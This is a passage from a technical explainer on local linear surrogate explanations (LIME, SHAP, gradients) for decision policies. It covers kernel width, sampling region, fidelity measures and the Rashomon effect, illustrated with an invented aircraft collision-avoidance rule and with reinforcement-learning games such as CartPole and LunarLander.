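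When a policy has scores, there is a strong reason to fit their differences, which can show roughly how far away a switch is even where the action doesn't change. In the invented example, the difference at h = 20 m is 0.192 and its slope is 0.0088 per metre. Dividing the difference by the slope suggests that climb would stop being the higher-scoring action if the aircraft were about 22 m lower. The actual switch is 20 m lower, at h = 0. A surrogate fitted to the actions in a small region around h = 20 would have weights of zero, so it would not show that a switch was near. Real score differences can be less regular than in this example. ACAS X interpolates its scores, so the slopes of their differences can jump from one grid cell to the next.

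### When a gradient is informative

A gradient describes a single point, but a reader usually wants to know about the states around it. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out when a gradient reveals anything about those states. They assume that the reader knows the model's output for one case and a class of functions that includes the model. They call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other cases, it rules out some pattern of outputs that was possible before.

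Gradients fail this test for decision trees, even shallow ones. Every tree's output is constant in blocks, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The head-on policy has the same block structure. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and even for straight lines with tiny wiggles added. A wiggle can give the function any slope at the chosen point without changing its values at the sampled cases.

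A gradient is informative about nearby cases if there is a limit on how fast it can change, or if the reader knows it is stable around the case. An analyst can provide some evidence of stability by refitting the surrogate over regions of several widths. If the weights barely change between 5 m and 20 m, a reader has more reason to rely on them within 20 m, although no finite set of queries can rule out fluctuations between the samples.

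The negative results hold for every function in these classes, even the well-behaved ones, so a model's gradient can be informative only if the analyst knows more about the model. The analyst does know something more about an interpolated score table, because its grid limits where the slopes can jump. A neural network trained to imitate the table has no such limit unless its designers impose one.

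### How kernel width can cancel a feature

LIME sets its region through the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived an exact formula for the effect of this width. They studied the version of LIME for tables of numbers, which by default divides each input into four bins at its quartiles. Each surrogate feature is then 1 if a sample falls in the same bin as the case and 0 otherwise.

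To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that the model is itself linear, with slope aⱼ for input j, that the samples come from a normal distribution, and that the fit has no penalty. With many samples, LIME's weight for input j then approaches a value that we can write as

aⱼ · (mean of xⱼ inside the case's bin − mean of xⱼ outside it)

Both means use the kernel's sample weights. An input with zero slope gets zero weight, as it should. Every other input's weight is proportional to its slope, but the constant of proportionality differs between inputs, so the weights can rank the inputs wrongly. In one experiment, the model is 10·x₁ − 10·x₂ and ignores eight other inputs. The two slopes are equally steep, but LIME's weights are about 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second input's weight is zero.

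The cancellation is easy to reproduce with altitudes. Let h have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 50 m, so the quartile boundaries are at −33.7, 0 and 33.7 m. The case is at h = 25 m, and the score rises by 0.01 per metre everywhere. Applying the formula with the kernel exp(−distance²/2ν²) gives:

| Kernel width ν (m) | LIME's weight on "h is between 0 and 33.7 m" |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.09 |
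| 34.7 | 0 |
| 100 | +0.16 |

With a narrow kernel, most of the samples that count outside the bin lie just above it, at 34 m or more, so being in the bin means being lower than the alternative. A wide kernel also includes the many samples below zero, so being in the bin means being higher. At 34.7 m the two groups balance. The score function is the same straight line throughout, but a reader who saw only the middle row would think altitude did not matter.

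Very small kernel widths don't help, because nearly all the samples with non-negligible weight then fall in the same bin as the case being explained, and the surrogate becomes a constant. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the formulas to some non-linear functions and finds further artefacts when a function's own blocks do not line up with LIME's bins. For a policy with a few physical inputs, the simplest solution is to leave out the bins. Least squares on the unbinned altitude returns the slope of 0.01 at every kernel width.

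### Explanation methods as local approximations

LIME's kernel is one of many ways to define a neighbourhood. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular explanation methods all fit a simple model g to f around a state by minimising the average error. The methods differ only in how they sample the surrounding states and how they measure error.

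One group of methods adds random noise to the inputs. For normally distributed noise, SmoothGrad gives the best-matching slope by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the state. As the noise shrinks, this average approaches the plain gradient. Another group switches inputs on and off or scales them towards zero. It includes Integrated Gradients, the on-off form of LIME, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by weighted regression.

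The two groups of methods give different weights even for a linear model. Methods that add noise recover the model's weights, while those that switch or scale inputs return each weight multiplied by the input's value, which is the input's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. Han and colleagues recommend added noise for continuous inputs, arguing that a method should at least recover a model that is already linear.

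They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the lowest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For the signed code, d is 1, because the policy jumps from −1 to +1 at h = 0 and no linear function can come closer than 1 to both values there. A constant surrogate of +1 fits perfectly around h = 30 m and t = 20 s, but its error at h = −30 m is 2. If the policy itself is linear, d is zero, so the theorem does not rule out a surrogate that fits everywhere.

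The theorem is unsurprising, since a line cannot follow a step, but the researchers' experiments have more practical consequences. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained to predict life expectancy from 20 measures of a country's health, economy and population. They then tested each method by altering the inputs it ranked as least important and measuring how much the prediction changed. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other switching or scaling methods did best when those inputs were replaced with zero. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when a little noise was added instead. Because the best method depended on the test, an analyst has to choose the region before comparing surrogates.

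### Why explanations of similar cases disagree

If the weights depend on the region, and the region moves with the case, then two nearly identical cases can have different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this by searching near a case x for the neighbour x′ that maximises

‖w(x) − w(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖

Here w(x) is the list of weights that explains x, and the double bars measure distance. A large value means a small change in x changes the explanation a lot. Explanations from LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) were stable on a linear classifier with two inputs, but varied considerably between neighbouring points on a small neural network. Adding slight noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the network's confidence but sometimes changed the explanation dramatically. For one photograph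 of a dog, the probability of the predicted breed moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient-based explanation changed remarkably.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves raise the objection that a faithful explanation of an erratic model should be erratic too. The head-on policy supports this. With regions that extend 5 s either side of the case, the weight on t is 0 at t = 24 s and −0.054 at t = 26 s. The advisory is the same in both states, but only the region around 26 s extends past the switch at 30 s. Forcing the two explanations to agree would hide that difference.

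Other disagreements come only from random sampling and can't be justified in the same way. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs and compared the 20 image patches with the largest weights in each run. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of patches two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. With LIME's default kernel width for images, the index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, which means that two lists of 20 shared about 11 patches.

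LIME switches off about half the patches in a typical sample and relies on the kernel to make the fit local by discounting samples that differ too much from the original image. At the default width of 0.25, a single missing patch already cuts a sample's weight to about one ten-millionth. In an image of 20 patches, a sample with half of them missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The samples therefore have almost no influence on the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls the feature weights towards zero.

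GLIME draws its samples nearby and gives them equal weight. One version converges to the same solution as LIME as the number of samples grows, but its explanations were stable with 200 to 400 samples. The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose an analyst samples h from −200 to 200 m and t from 0 to 40 s but cares about a region 20 m by 10 s. Only about 12 of every 1,000 samples will fall inside that region, and drawing all 1,000 there takes no more computation.

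### Is there a best width?

Better sampling removes noise but does not determine how wide the region should be. *OptiLIME* (2020) treats the choice of width as a trade-off. As the kernel widens, R² falls because the model can curve more within the region, while the weights become more stable because the inputs vary more. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a related bound for normally distributed noise. Per unit of movement in the case, the weights can change by at most the model's steepest slope divided by twice the noise's standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation doubles the limit.

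The argument about R² assumes a smooth model. For the advisory at t = 20 s, R² rises from 0.23 at a width of 12 s to 0.56 at a width of 20 s, so an analyst who chose the width by R² alone would pick the widest region in the table. *BayLIME* (2020) concludes that there is no effective way to find the best kernel settings, and instead measures how much the weights change across a range of plausible widths. It is sensible to report this change even without a way to find the best width.

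Another option is to replace the linear surrogate with a non-linear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that, in tests with three types of classifier, its more flexible local model had lower and less variable errors than LIME's. However, a non-linear surrogate does not have one weight per input that applies throughout the region.

A surrogate fitted over a wide region can also be less accurate near the point it is meant to explain, and an overall error figure can hide this. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted local surrogates to a neural network with two inputs, at 50 points where the network was almost evenly split between two classes. The average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within 0.3 units of the point. The samples were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each input, so only about 4% of them fell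 that close. These samples had little influence on the fit, although they were the states the explanation was about.

Burger also explained 250 predictions of an income classifier using several ways of sampling the same neighbourhood. The choice of sampling method affected the weights more than it affected the error on held-out samples. An analyst therefore cannot choose a region by checking that the surrogate fits well.

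### Moving the region to the decision boundary

Some researchers have moved the centre of the region instead of adjusting its width. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that LIME's fitted boundaries for three scattered cases had similar slopes, although the classifier's real boundary ran in different directions near each case. LIME had sampled the whole dataset, so the features that mattered overall outweighed those that mattered locally.

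Their method searches outwards from the case until it finds a point with a different prediction. It then samples evenly in a ball around that point and fits the surrogate there. They tested it on random forests for four public datasets, scoring how well each surrogate separated the forest's two classes close to the case, where 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned narrower width | Ball around the nearest boundary |
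|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing LIME's kernel gained at most 0.03, while moving the region gained 0.10 to 0.18 over default LIME. Moving the region also changes what the weights mean. They now show which inputs would take the case across the nearest boundary.

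However, which boundary is nearest depends on how altitude and time are scaled. At h = 40 m and t = 25 s, the head-on policy's climb ends if the aircraft gains just over 10 m or has 5 s more remaining. Dividing each distance by the input's range, 100 m and 40 s, gives 0.10 for altitude and 0.125 for time, so the surrogate explains the altitude limit. If the analyst had sampled times up to 60 s, the scaled time distance would be 0.083 and the surrogate would explain the time limit instead. Fitting one surrogate at each nearby boundary avoids this arbitrary choice.

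Another approach groups states by how the model behaves in them. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that uses x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is at most zero, and x₃ and x₄ when it is positive. They show that Shapley values assign importance to x₃ and x₄ even when x₆ is negative and the model does not use them, and that LIME also does not reliably identify the right inputs. For each observation, their method measures how much worse the prediction becomes without each input. It then groups observations for which these changes are similar and reports each input's average importance within the group.

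Many policies have switches like x₆. In the head-on policy, altitude determines whether time matters, so a region that spans the 50 m limit mixes states where time matters with states where it doesn't. Grouping states by behaviour would help separate them, but the reader would then need a description of each group as well as its weights.

### Choosing a region that suits the question

No width or centre is best for every purpose, so the analyst has to choose the region based on what the reader wants to know. The natural region for describing everyday behaviour is the set of encounters the aircraft actually has, in their usual proportions. For studying a faulty altimeter, it is the range of readings the fault could produce. Suppose the reading is h = 10 m with 10 s left. The weight on h is zero if the error is at most 5 m, because no error that small changes the advisory, but it is 0.056 per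 metre if the error can reach 15 m, which is enough to turn a climb into a descent.

A pilot may want to know what could change the advisory in the next few seconds. The region is then the set of states the aircraft can reach in that time. We assume h can change by up to 5 m per second in either direction, and we look 4 s ahead. To sample a state, we draw an elapsed time uniformly from 0 to 4 s, then draw h uniformly from the values the aircraft could reach by then.

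From altitude h = 30 m and time t = 32 s, the aircraft can reach altitudes between 10 and 50 m, so only the 30-second threshold matters. The weights are 0 on h and −0.375 per second on t. From h = 48 m and t = 20 s, the aircraft may drift past 50 m and lose its advisory, and the weights become −0.053 per metre on h and +0.105 per second on t. One standard deviation of altitude then changes the prediction about three times as much as one standard deviation of time.

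The second weight on t needs careful interpretation, because every reachable state is below 30 s, where only altitude affects the advisory. Time still has a weight because the region is a wedge in which a larger share of the reachable altitudes lies above 50 m as time passes. Sampling a rectangle, with h from 28 to 68 m at every time, would reduce the weight on t to zero, but it would include states the aircraft cannot reach, such as 68 m after one second.

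Realistic limits are harder to set when the inputs depend on each other in complicated ways. In Burger's income data, about 73% of the samples made with simple noise broke a physical limit, such as by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between inputs made no difference. Many inputs were at or near zero, so symmetrical noise pushed them below zero about half the time. Resampling real records close to the case is one way to stay within the limits, if there are enough of them.

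In *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) used LIME to explain a learned policy that divides a radar's time between up to five targets. They ran the policy, recorded the states that occurred, and used the spread of each input to set the size of LIME's perturbations. Tracking errors grow with a target's distance, so they perturbed only the other inputs and trained a small network to predict the errors from them. The average difference between the surrogate's actions and the policy's fell from 2.27 to 1.95. Each explanation took 1.7 s instead of 0.42 s, which matters if an operator needs it in real time.

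A report of the weights is incomplete unless it states the region used to fit them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends describing where a local surrogate is valid and how the samples were drawn, and checking the surrogate's R² in that neighbourhood. For the head-on policy, a full report would give weights of 0.0225 per metre on h and 0 on t, with an R² of 0.56. It would also state that advisories were coded +1, 0 and −1, and that h and t were sampled independently and uniformly, with h from −50 to 50 m and t from 0 to 40 s.

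## How closely the surrogate matches the policy

A surrogate with an R² of only 0.56 may still choose the same action as the policy in almost every state. R² is one measure of fidelity, and other measures can rank the same surrogates differently. A surrogate could have perfect fidelity to a policy that causes aircraft collisions, because all of these measures compare the surrogate only with the policy.

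### Three measures of fidelity

R² compares the surrogate's predictions g(s) with the policy's outputs f(s):

R² = 1 − Σ (f(s) − g(s))² ÷ Σ (f(s) − mean of f)²

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean output scores 0. The score can be negative on states left out of the fit, where the surrogate may predict worse than the mean does. Burger generalises the formula by letting the analyst replace the mean with any stated reference predictor. In the two-input experiment described earlier, with a constant as the reference, this score averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the point the surrogate was meant to explain.

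The agreement rate is the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action, after rounding if the surrogate predicts a number.

To measure return, the analyst lets the surrogate act in the policy's place for many episodes and compares the average total reward. This requires a simulator, and it tests the surrogate in the states that its own actions lead to. Dividing one return by the other gives a simple percentage, but the percentage can mislead when returns are small or negative. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use a scale on which random actions score 0 and the original policy scores 1:

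(surrogate's return − random return) ÷ (policy's return − random return)

Suppose a policy gets a reward of 20, random actions get −180 and the surrogate gets 40. The surrogate's reward is 200% of the policy's, but the surrogate scores only 1.1 on a scale where random actions score 0 and the policy scores 1.

### The measures applied to the simple policy

Three of the earlier fits to the simple head-on policy show how far R² and agreement can differ. In each, t runs from 0 to 40 s, and we round the prediction to the nearest action code.

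| | Any advisory, h within 50 m | Signed code, h within 50 m | Signed code, h within 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.009 |
| Agreement, all states | 97% | 53% | 81% |
| Agreement of the best constant answer | 75% | 38% | 81% |
| Agreement where the policy gives an advisory | 96% | 56% | 0% |
| Agreement where it gives none | 100% | 44% | 100% |

The "any advisory" line passes one half at 28.9 s, and the policy switches at 30 s. The two disagree only between those times, in 2.8% of the states. Everywhere else, rounding removes the errors that keep R² low.

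Even the remaining 2.8% disagreement comes from the rounding rule. *Context-Adaptive Inference* lists AUC among the possible measures of fidelity but does not apply it to policies. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen state with an advisory has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen state without one. It equals 1 for this surrogate because the prediction falls steadily with t. Some cut-off therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.47 raises agreement to 100%.

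The signed fit over the same region has the same R² but agrees with the policy in only 53% of states. Its prediction is 0.0225·h, so at any time it gives a climb advisory when h is above 22 m, a descend advisory when h is below −22 m, and no advisory in between. Two aircraft in level flight 10 m apart in altitude would therefore get no advisory before colliding.

Widening the region to 200 m gives the opposite combination, with R² close to zero but agreement at 81%. The surrogate's predictions stay between −0.07 and 0.07, so it never gives an advisory, and an aircraft that followed it would have no collision avoidance. It still agrees with the policy in the 81% of states where the policy gives no advisory.

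### Agreement for each action

A single agreement rate hides this failure because advisories are rare. If a policy gave advisories in 1% of states, a surrogate that never gave one would score 99%. An analyst should therefore report agreement separately for each of the policy's actions, along with the score from always choosing the most common action. For the 200 m fit, agreement is 0% for climb, 0% for descend and 100% for no advisory.

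It also helps to measure agreement in both directions. The policy climbs in 75% of the cases where the signed surrogate for the 50 m region climbs, but the surrogate climbs in only 56% of the cases where the policy does. A confusion matrix, which is a table with the policy's actions as rows and the surrogate's as columns, gives both rates.

Such a table was useful in a trial of two unmanned boats on the Charles River in Boston. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict which of six behaviours a boat was carrying out. The tree was right about 90% of the time in simulated missions and 99% of the time on the river. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the river trial never used the "hold position" behaviour, which the tree had confused with others in simulation. All the errors on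 the river were between surveying and travelling, a pattern that can't be seen from the 99% figure alone. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the tree lacked an input that would tell the two apart.

Agreement per action still treats every disagreement over a climb as equally serious. If the policy has scores for its actions, the analyst can weight each state by how much the choice of action matters there. One of the imitation methods that Kohler and colleagues tested does this during fitting. It weights each state by the gap between the state's value under the original policy and the score of the worst action. The same weights can be used to measure agreement. Suppose climb scores 0.90 in two states, and descend, the only other action, scores 0.89 in the first and 0.20 in the second. The weights are then 0.01 and 0.70. A surrogate that climbs only in the second state has an agreement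 rate of 50%, but a weighted rate of 0.70/0.71, or 99%.

### Linear surrogates in three games

ReShap provides the most detailed comparison of return for linear surrogates of policies with more than two actions. Qian and colleagues trained policies for Ms. Pac-Man, RoadRunner and LunarLander, which have 9, 18 and 4 actions. For each game, they trained policies with DQN, which learns a score for every action, and with PPO and A2C, which learn action probabilities. They fitted three kinds of surrogate to the recorded play and then let each surrogate play the game. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original policy's.

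| Game and training algorithm | Linear regression | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 64.3 | 74.1 | about 100 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 41.9 | 87.1 | about 100 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | about 0 | 107.0 | 102.7 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | about 0 | 90.5 | 98.9 |
| LunarLander, PPO | −258.1 | 99.1 | 81.8 |
| LunarLander, A2C | −598.8 | 44.9 | 55.0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | −1,471.0 | 198.4 | 45.6 |

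The table omits A2C for the two Atari games because each policy chose the same action throughout, action 8 in Ms. Pac-Man and action 4 in RoadRunner. A surrogate that always picks that action, with zero weight on every feature, therefore has perfect fidelity on both agreement and return.

Linear regression did worst in every row because it predicts the action's number, and the numbering is arbitrary. In LunarLander, 0 means do nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 fires the main engine and 3 fires the right engine. A prediction that rises smoothly from "do nothing" to "main engine" has to pass through "left engine" on the way. Small errors of this kind added up over an episode until the lander crashed. Logistic regression is also linear, but it avoids this problem by calculating a weighted sum of the features for each action and picking the action with the highest sum. Linear regression's poor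 results therefore don't show that linear models are too simple for these games.

A single worked example does not reveal this failure. For one LunarLander state, the regression predicts 2.02, which rounds to 2, the correct action (fire the main engine), and its largest positive term comes from the speed of descent. A person would expect this explanation, but the surrogate that produced it crashes the lander. Qian and colleagues warn that recovering the action in individual states is weak evidence about the return.

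Logistic regression gives a longer explanation than linear regression. LunarLander has eight features, so the linear regression consists of nine numbers and the logistic regression of 36. For RoadRunner, the logistic regression can have as many as 306. The linear regression is the easiest surrogate to read, but in these games it is also the least faithful to the policy.

### When agreement and return conflict

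For the DQN policy in LunarLander, the decision tree agreed with the policy in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, but the tree earned only 46% of the policy's return while logistic regression earned 198%. Qian and Zhao found similar mismatches between agreement and return in an earlier study, which fitted surrogates to a few boundary states. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic surrogate had 82.9% agreement but a poor return. In RoadRunner, a tree with only 54.7% agreement earned more than the policy it imitated.

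A few of the surrogate's mistakes can be fatal, such as failing to slow down just above the ground. Many other disagreements with the policy do no harm because the two actions are about equally good. Early mistakes can also take the surrogate into states that the policy never visited, where its later choices may be worse.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That is reasonable for someone who wants a readable policy to replace the original, but less so for someone who wants to explain the original. Their surrogate earned twice the policy's return and chose differently in 27% of states, so it clearly does not behave like the policy. Its weights describe a better way to land, which may not be how the policy lands. For an explanation, agreement in the states of interest matters more than return. Return is still useful as a warning,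 because a large change in either direction shows that some of the disagreements are important.

### Simpler tasks

Linear surrogates have a much better record on small control problems with two actions. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, tested their method SILVER on CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy reads the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. For the DQN policy, the surrogate pushes left when

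−0.5·x − 0.687·v − 1.09·θ − ω − 0.018

is positive, and right otherwise. If rightward is positive, the weights on θ and ω mean that the cart should follow the pole: when the pole leans or falls to the right, push right. The surrogates for DQN, PPO and A2C all earned the maximum return of 500.

In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to build up speed to climb out. Two of the three surrogates had higher returns than the policies they came from, and the third had slightly lower returns. All three also had returns that varied less between episodes. Li and colleagues used only ten episodes per test, so small differences mean little, but the perfect CartPole scores are convincing evidence that one linear rule is enough for that task.

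In a larger study, Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 simplified copies of neural-network policies, including linear models, decision trees and small networks. The copies almost always matched the original's return on classic control tasks such as CartPole, but they usually fell well short on simulated robots and Atari games.

Copies trained only on states that the original policy visited did worse than copies trained with DAgger, which lets the copy act, records the states it reaches and labels them with the original policy's actions. DAgger could also improve a linear surrogate's return, but it would change the states the surrogate is fitted to, and therefore its weights.

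### Does a close match make the weights trustworthy?

Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect its output, has an established rule for judging how closely a linear regression matches a model. In the textbook *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2008), Andrea Saltelli and colleagues treat R² as the fraction of the model's variance that the regression accounts for. If R² is 0.9, an analyst can use the coefficients to rank the inputs, but they don't explain the other 10% of the variance. Many analysts ask for an R² of at least 0.7.

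The rule uses standardised regression coefficients, which are standardised weights divided by the standard deviation of the output. When the inputs are independent, the square of each coefficient is that input's share of the output variance, and 1 − R² is the share left unexplained.

The ranking of two inputs is safe when the gap between their shares is larger than the unexplained share. Suppose the shares are 0.60 and 0.30, leaving 0.10 unexplained. Even if the whole remainder belonged to the second input, its share would reach only 0.40, so the order would not change. In the earlier fit to the altitude difference and time, the shares were 0.39 and 0.04, with 0.57 unexplained. The gap is smaller than the remainder, so the weights alone could not establish that the altitude difference mattered more, although the policy's own variance showed that it did.

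*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) applies the same principle to a neural network that marks essays. The study interpreted the features only after its surrogates, which were random forests, had matched the network's marks on held-out essays with an R² of 0.81 to 0.95, leaving 5% to 19% of the variation unexplained.

A fixed threshold works poorly for a policy's actions, however. If an output switches once between 0 and 1 as a uniformly sampled input increases, and a fraction p of the states lies on one side of the switch, a linear fit has

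R² = 3p(1 − p)

This is at most 0.75, and it is 0.56 for the 30-second switch, where p is 0.75. A threshold of 0.7 would reject the "any advisory" surrogate, even though it correctly shows that only time matters and locates the switch to within about a second. The rule is more useful for scores, which can vary smoothly.

### Equally good surrogates with different weights

High fidelity does not by itself justify trust in the weights, because many different sets of weights can often achieve it. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

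Agreement constrains the weights least, because it depends only on where the prediction crosses a cut-off. Making the "any advisory" line ten times steeper around its crossing at 28.9 s changes the weight from −0.028 to −0.28 per second without changing a single action. In the 200 m fit, agreement does not even determine the sign of the weight on h. Any weight between −0.0025 and +0.0025 per metre keeps every prediction within 0.5 of zero, so the surrogate never gives an advisory and agreement stays at 81%.

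R² is stricter, but a small loss in R² can still allow a large change in a coefficient. With independent inputs, moving one standardised coefficient by δ from its best value lowers R² by δ², so a loss of 0.01 allows a change of 0.1. When inputs are correlated, the allowed change is multiplied by the square root of the VIF. At the earlier VIF of 676 it would be 2.6, which is more than enough to reverse the coefficient's sign.

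In Burger's tests on the income classifier, surrogates that were about equally accurate sometimes gave different features the largest weight. When he shuffled some or all of the features in samples of similar real records and refitted the surrogate, the average squared error on held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the feature with the largest weight changed in 16% to 20% of cases. It changed in 8% even when he only drew a fresh sample from the same records.

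CartPole may provide an example with policies. Qian and colleagues compared SILVER's linear surrogates with those from their own method, ReShap, over 100 episodes and found similar returns. For the PPO policy, SILVER gives the pole's angle and angular velocity equal weights, while ReShap gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight as the angular velocity. The two surrogates may describe separately trained policies, because the SILVER equations match, digit for digit, those that Li and colleagues had published. The comparison still shows that surrogates with very different weights can earn a good return on CartPole.

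*Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a neural network's output but predicted the real data less well than the network did, and in some cases less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. The paper attributes this to surrogates that miss the structure behind the network's advantage. A policy's skill could similarly lie in the few decisions that its surrogate gets wrong.

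Fidelity is a sensible first test, because the weights of a surrogate that matches the policy badly are unlikely to describe it well. An analyst can then collect several surrogates with nearly the same fidelity and report the range of each weight. If a weight is large and positive in all of them, that result doesn't depend on which of these surrogates the analyst chooses.

### Right actions for the wrong reasons

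Agreement on recorded states cannot show that the surrogate and the policy respond to the same inputs. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) tried to test this directly in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*. They trained neural-network policies on 13 Atari games, then trained decision trees to imitate them. The policies read raw pixels, but the trees read the positions and velocities of on-screen objects. On recorded play not used to train them, the trees' accuracy ranged from 58% in Boxing to 99.9% in Kung Fu Master.

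To find out whether a tree might be "getting the right answer for the wrong reason", they altered the objects that mattered most to the surrogate and checked whether the policy changed its action. For this test they used a surrogate made of 100 trees, and the procedure was as follows:

1. Rank the objects in a state by their Shapley values for the surrogate's prediction, and keep the top 10%.
2. Replace those objects' positions and velocities with values from other recorded states, making 800 altered versions.
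3. Select the version that most reduces the surrogate's support for its original action.
4. Show that version to the policy and see whether its action changes.

The researchers used the policy only in the last step, so they could not have selected alterations for their effect on it. With 200 altered states per game, the policy changed its action in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man.

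This is evidence that the surrogates had found objects that the policies use, but it has gaps. Sieusahai and Guzdial do not report how often altering randomly chosen objects changed the action, which might also be quite often. The altered screens may also be impossible in the game. And high agreement was evidently not a reliable sign that the surrogate and the policy depended on the same objects. In Asterix, Gopher and Atlantis, the single trees were over 95% accurate on unseen play, yet the policy changed its action in only 41% to 55% of cases. In Boxing, where the tree was least accurate, the policy changed its action in 86% of cases.

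The check is easy to run on a policy with physical inputs, and it should cover inputs with small weights as well as large ones. For example, the signed surrogate for the 50 m region has a positive weight on h and no weight on t. At h = 30 m and t = 20 s, both the surrogate and the policy advise a climb. Changing h to −30 m makes both advise a descent, so the surrogate passes on its most important input. But if h stays at 30 m and t changes to 35 s, the policy cancels its advisory while the surrogate still advises a climb. Checking only the top-ranked input would not have shown that the policy depends on time.

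### Should the surrogate replace the policy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust the explanation in any given case. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, and recommends building a readable model from the start for any high-stakes decision.

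By this argument, if a linear surrogate gets as much reward as the original policy, an engineer could use the surrogate instead. If it gets much less, its weights leave out something that matters. In CartPole, a linear rule reaches the maximum return, so there is little reason to keep the neural network. Kohler and colleagues likewise found that readable policies do not necessarily get less reward. In LunarLander, simplifying the policy did not reduce reward up to a point, and in Pong, only fairly simple policies solved the game.

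But a readable replacement isn't always available. In Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 input quantities, none of the simplified policies tested could solve the game. The tests covered only certain sizes and types of model, so a better readable policy may exist, but someone would still have to find it. In collision avoidance, the simple head-on rule is readable but much less safe than the optimal policy. Rudin could fairly answer that a better rule would also use vertical rate. The history of TCAS suggests that this approach has limits, since engineers could read each of its rules but struggled to predict how they would interact.

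Some readers also can't choose which policy to explain. An accident investigator, for example, has to explain the system that was on the aircraft, even if a simpler one would have been better. The investigator may not know in advance where the surrogate is wrong, but can query the policy to check whether the two agree in the state in question and to find nearby states where they differ. This shows whether the surrogate gives the policy's action in those states, but checking whether it does so for the same reason still requires changing the inputs.

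Rudin's advice is most persuasive before anyone has deployed a policy. An engineer can then fit a readable surrogate, run it in simulation and compare its return and safety with the original's. If the difference is negligible, the surrogate is the better policy to deploy, and its weights then describe exactly how the system decides.

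## Why the approximation fails outside the region where it was fitted

A linear surrogate gives a prediction for every state, even one unlike anything in its sample. Least squares keeps the errors small on average over the sampled states but doesn't limit them anywhere else. This matters when someone reuses an explanation, for example by applying the weights from one encounter to the next. In the new states, the policy's scores may curve away from the line, or its action may switch. The policy may also respond to mirror-image states in opposite ways, or its output may level off at a limit while the line continues past it.

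### Curvature

For a smooth score, the error has a known bound. Let the surrogate be the tangent at a state x₀, which is what a fit approaches as its region shrinks. Its error at another state x is at most

½ · M · (distance from x₀ to x)²

Here M is the largest curvature of the score between the two states, where curvature is the absolute value of the rate at which the slope changes. For a given M, doubling the distance quadruples the bound.

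In the invented example, the climb score minus the descend score is 0.01·h − 0.000001·h³. If the aircraft drops by r metres from h = 20 m, the tangent predicts a difference of 0.192 − 0.0088·r. The curvature between 0 and 20 m is at most 0.00012, so the error is at most 0.00006·r². The prediction stays larger than its possible error until r reaches 19.3 m, so climb must still score higher than descend after a drop of 19 m. The actual switch comes after a drop of 20 m.

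The tangent is inaccurate in the other direction. At h = 100 m, it predicts a difference of 0.90, but the true difference is zero.

The guarantee depends on knowing M, which is easy to find when the policy is given as a formula. If an analyst can only query the policy, M remains uncertain because the score could bend sharply between the queried states.

### Switches of action

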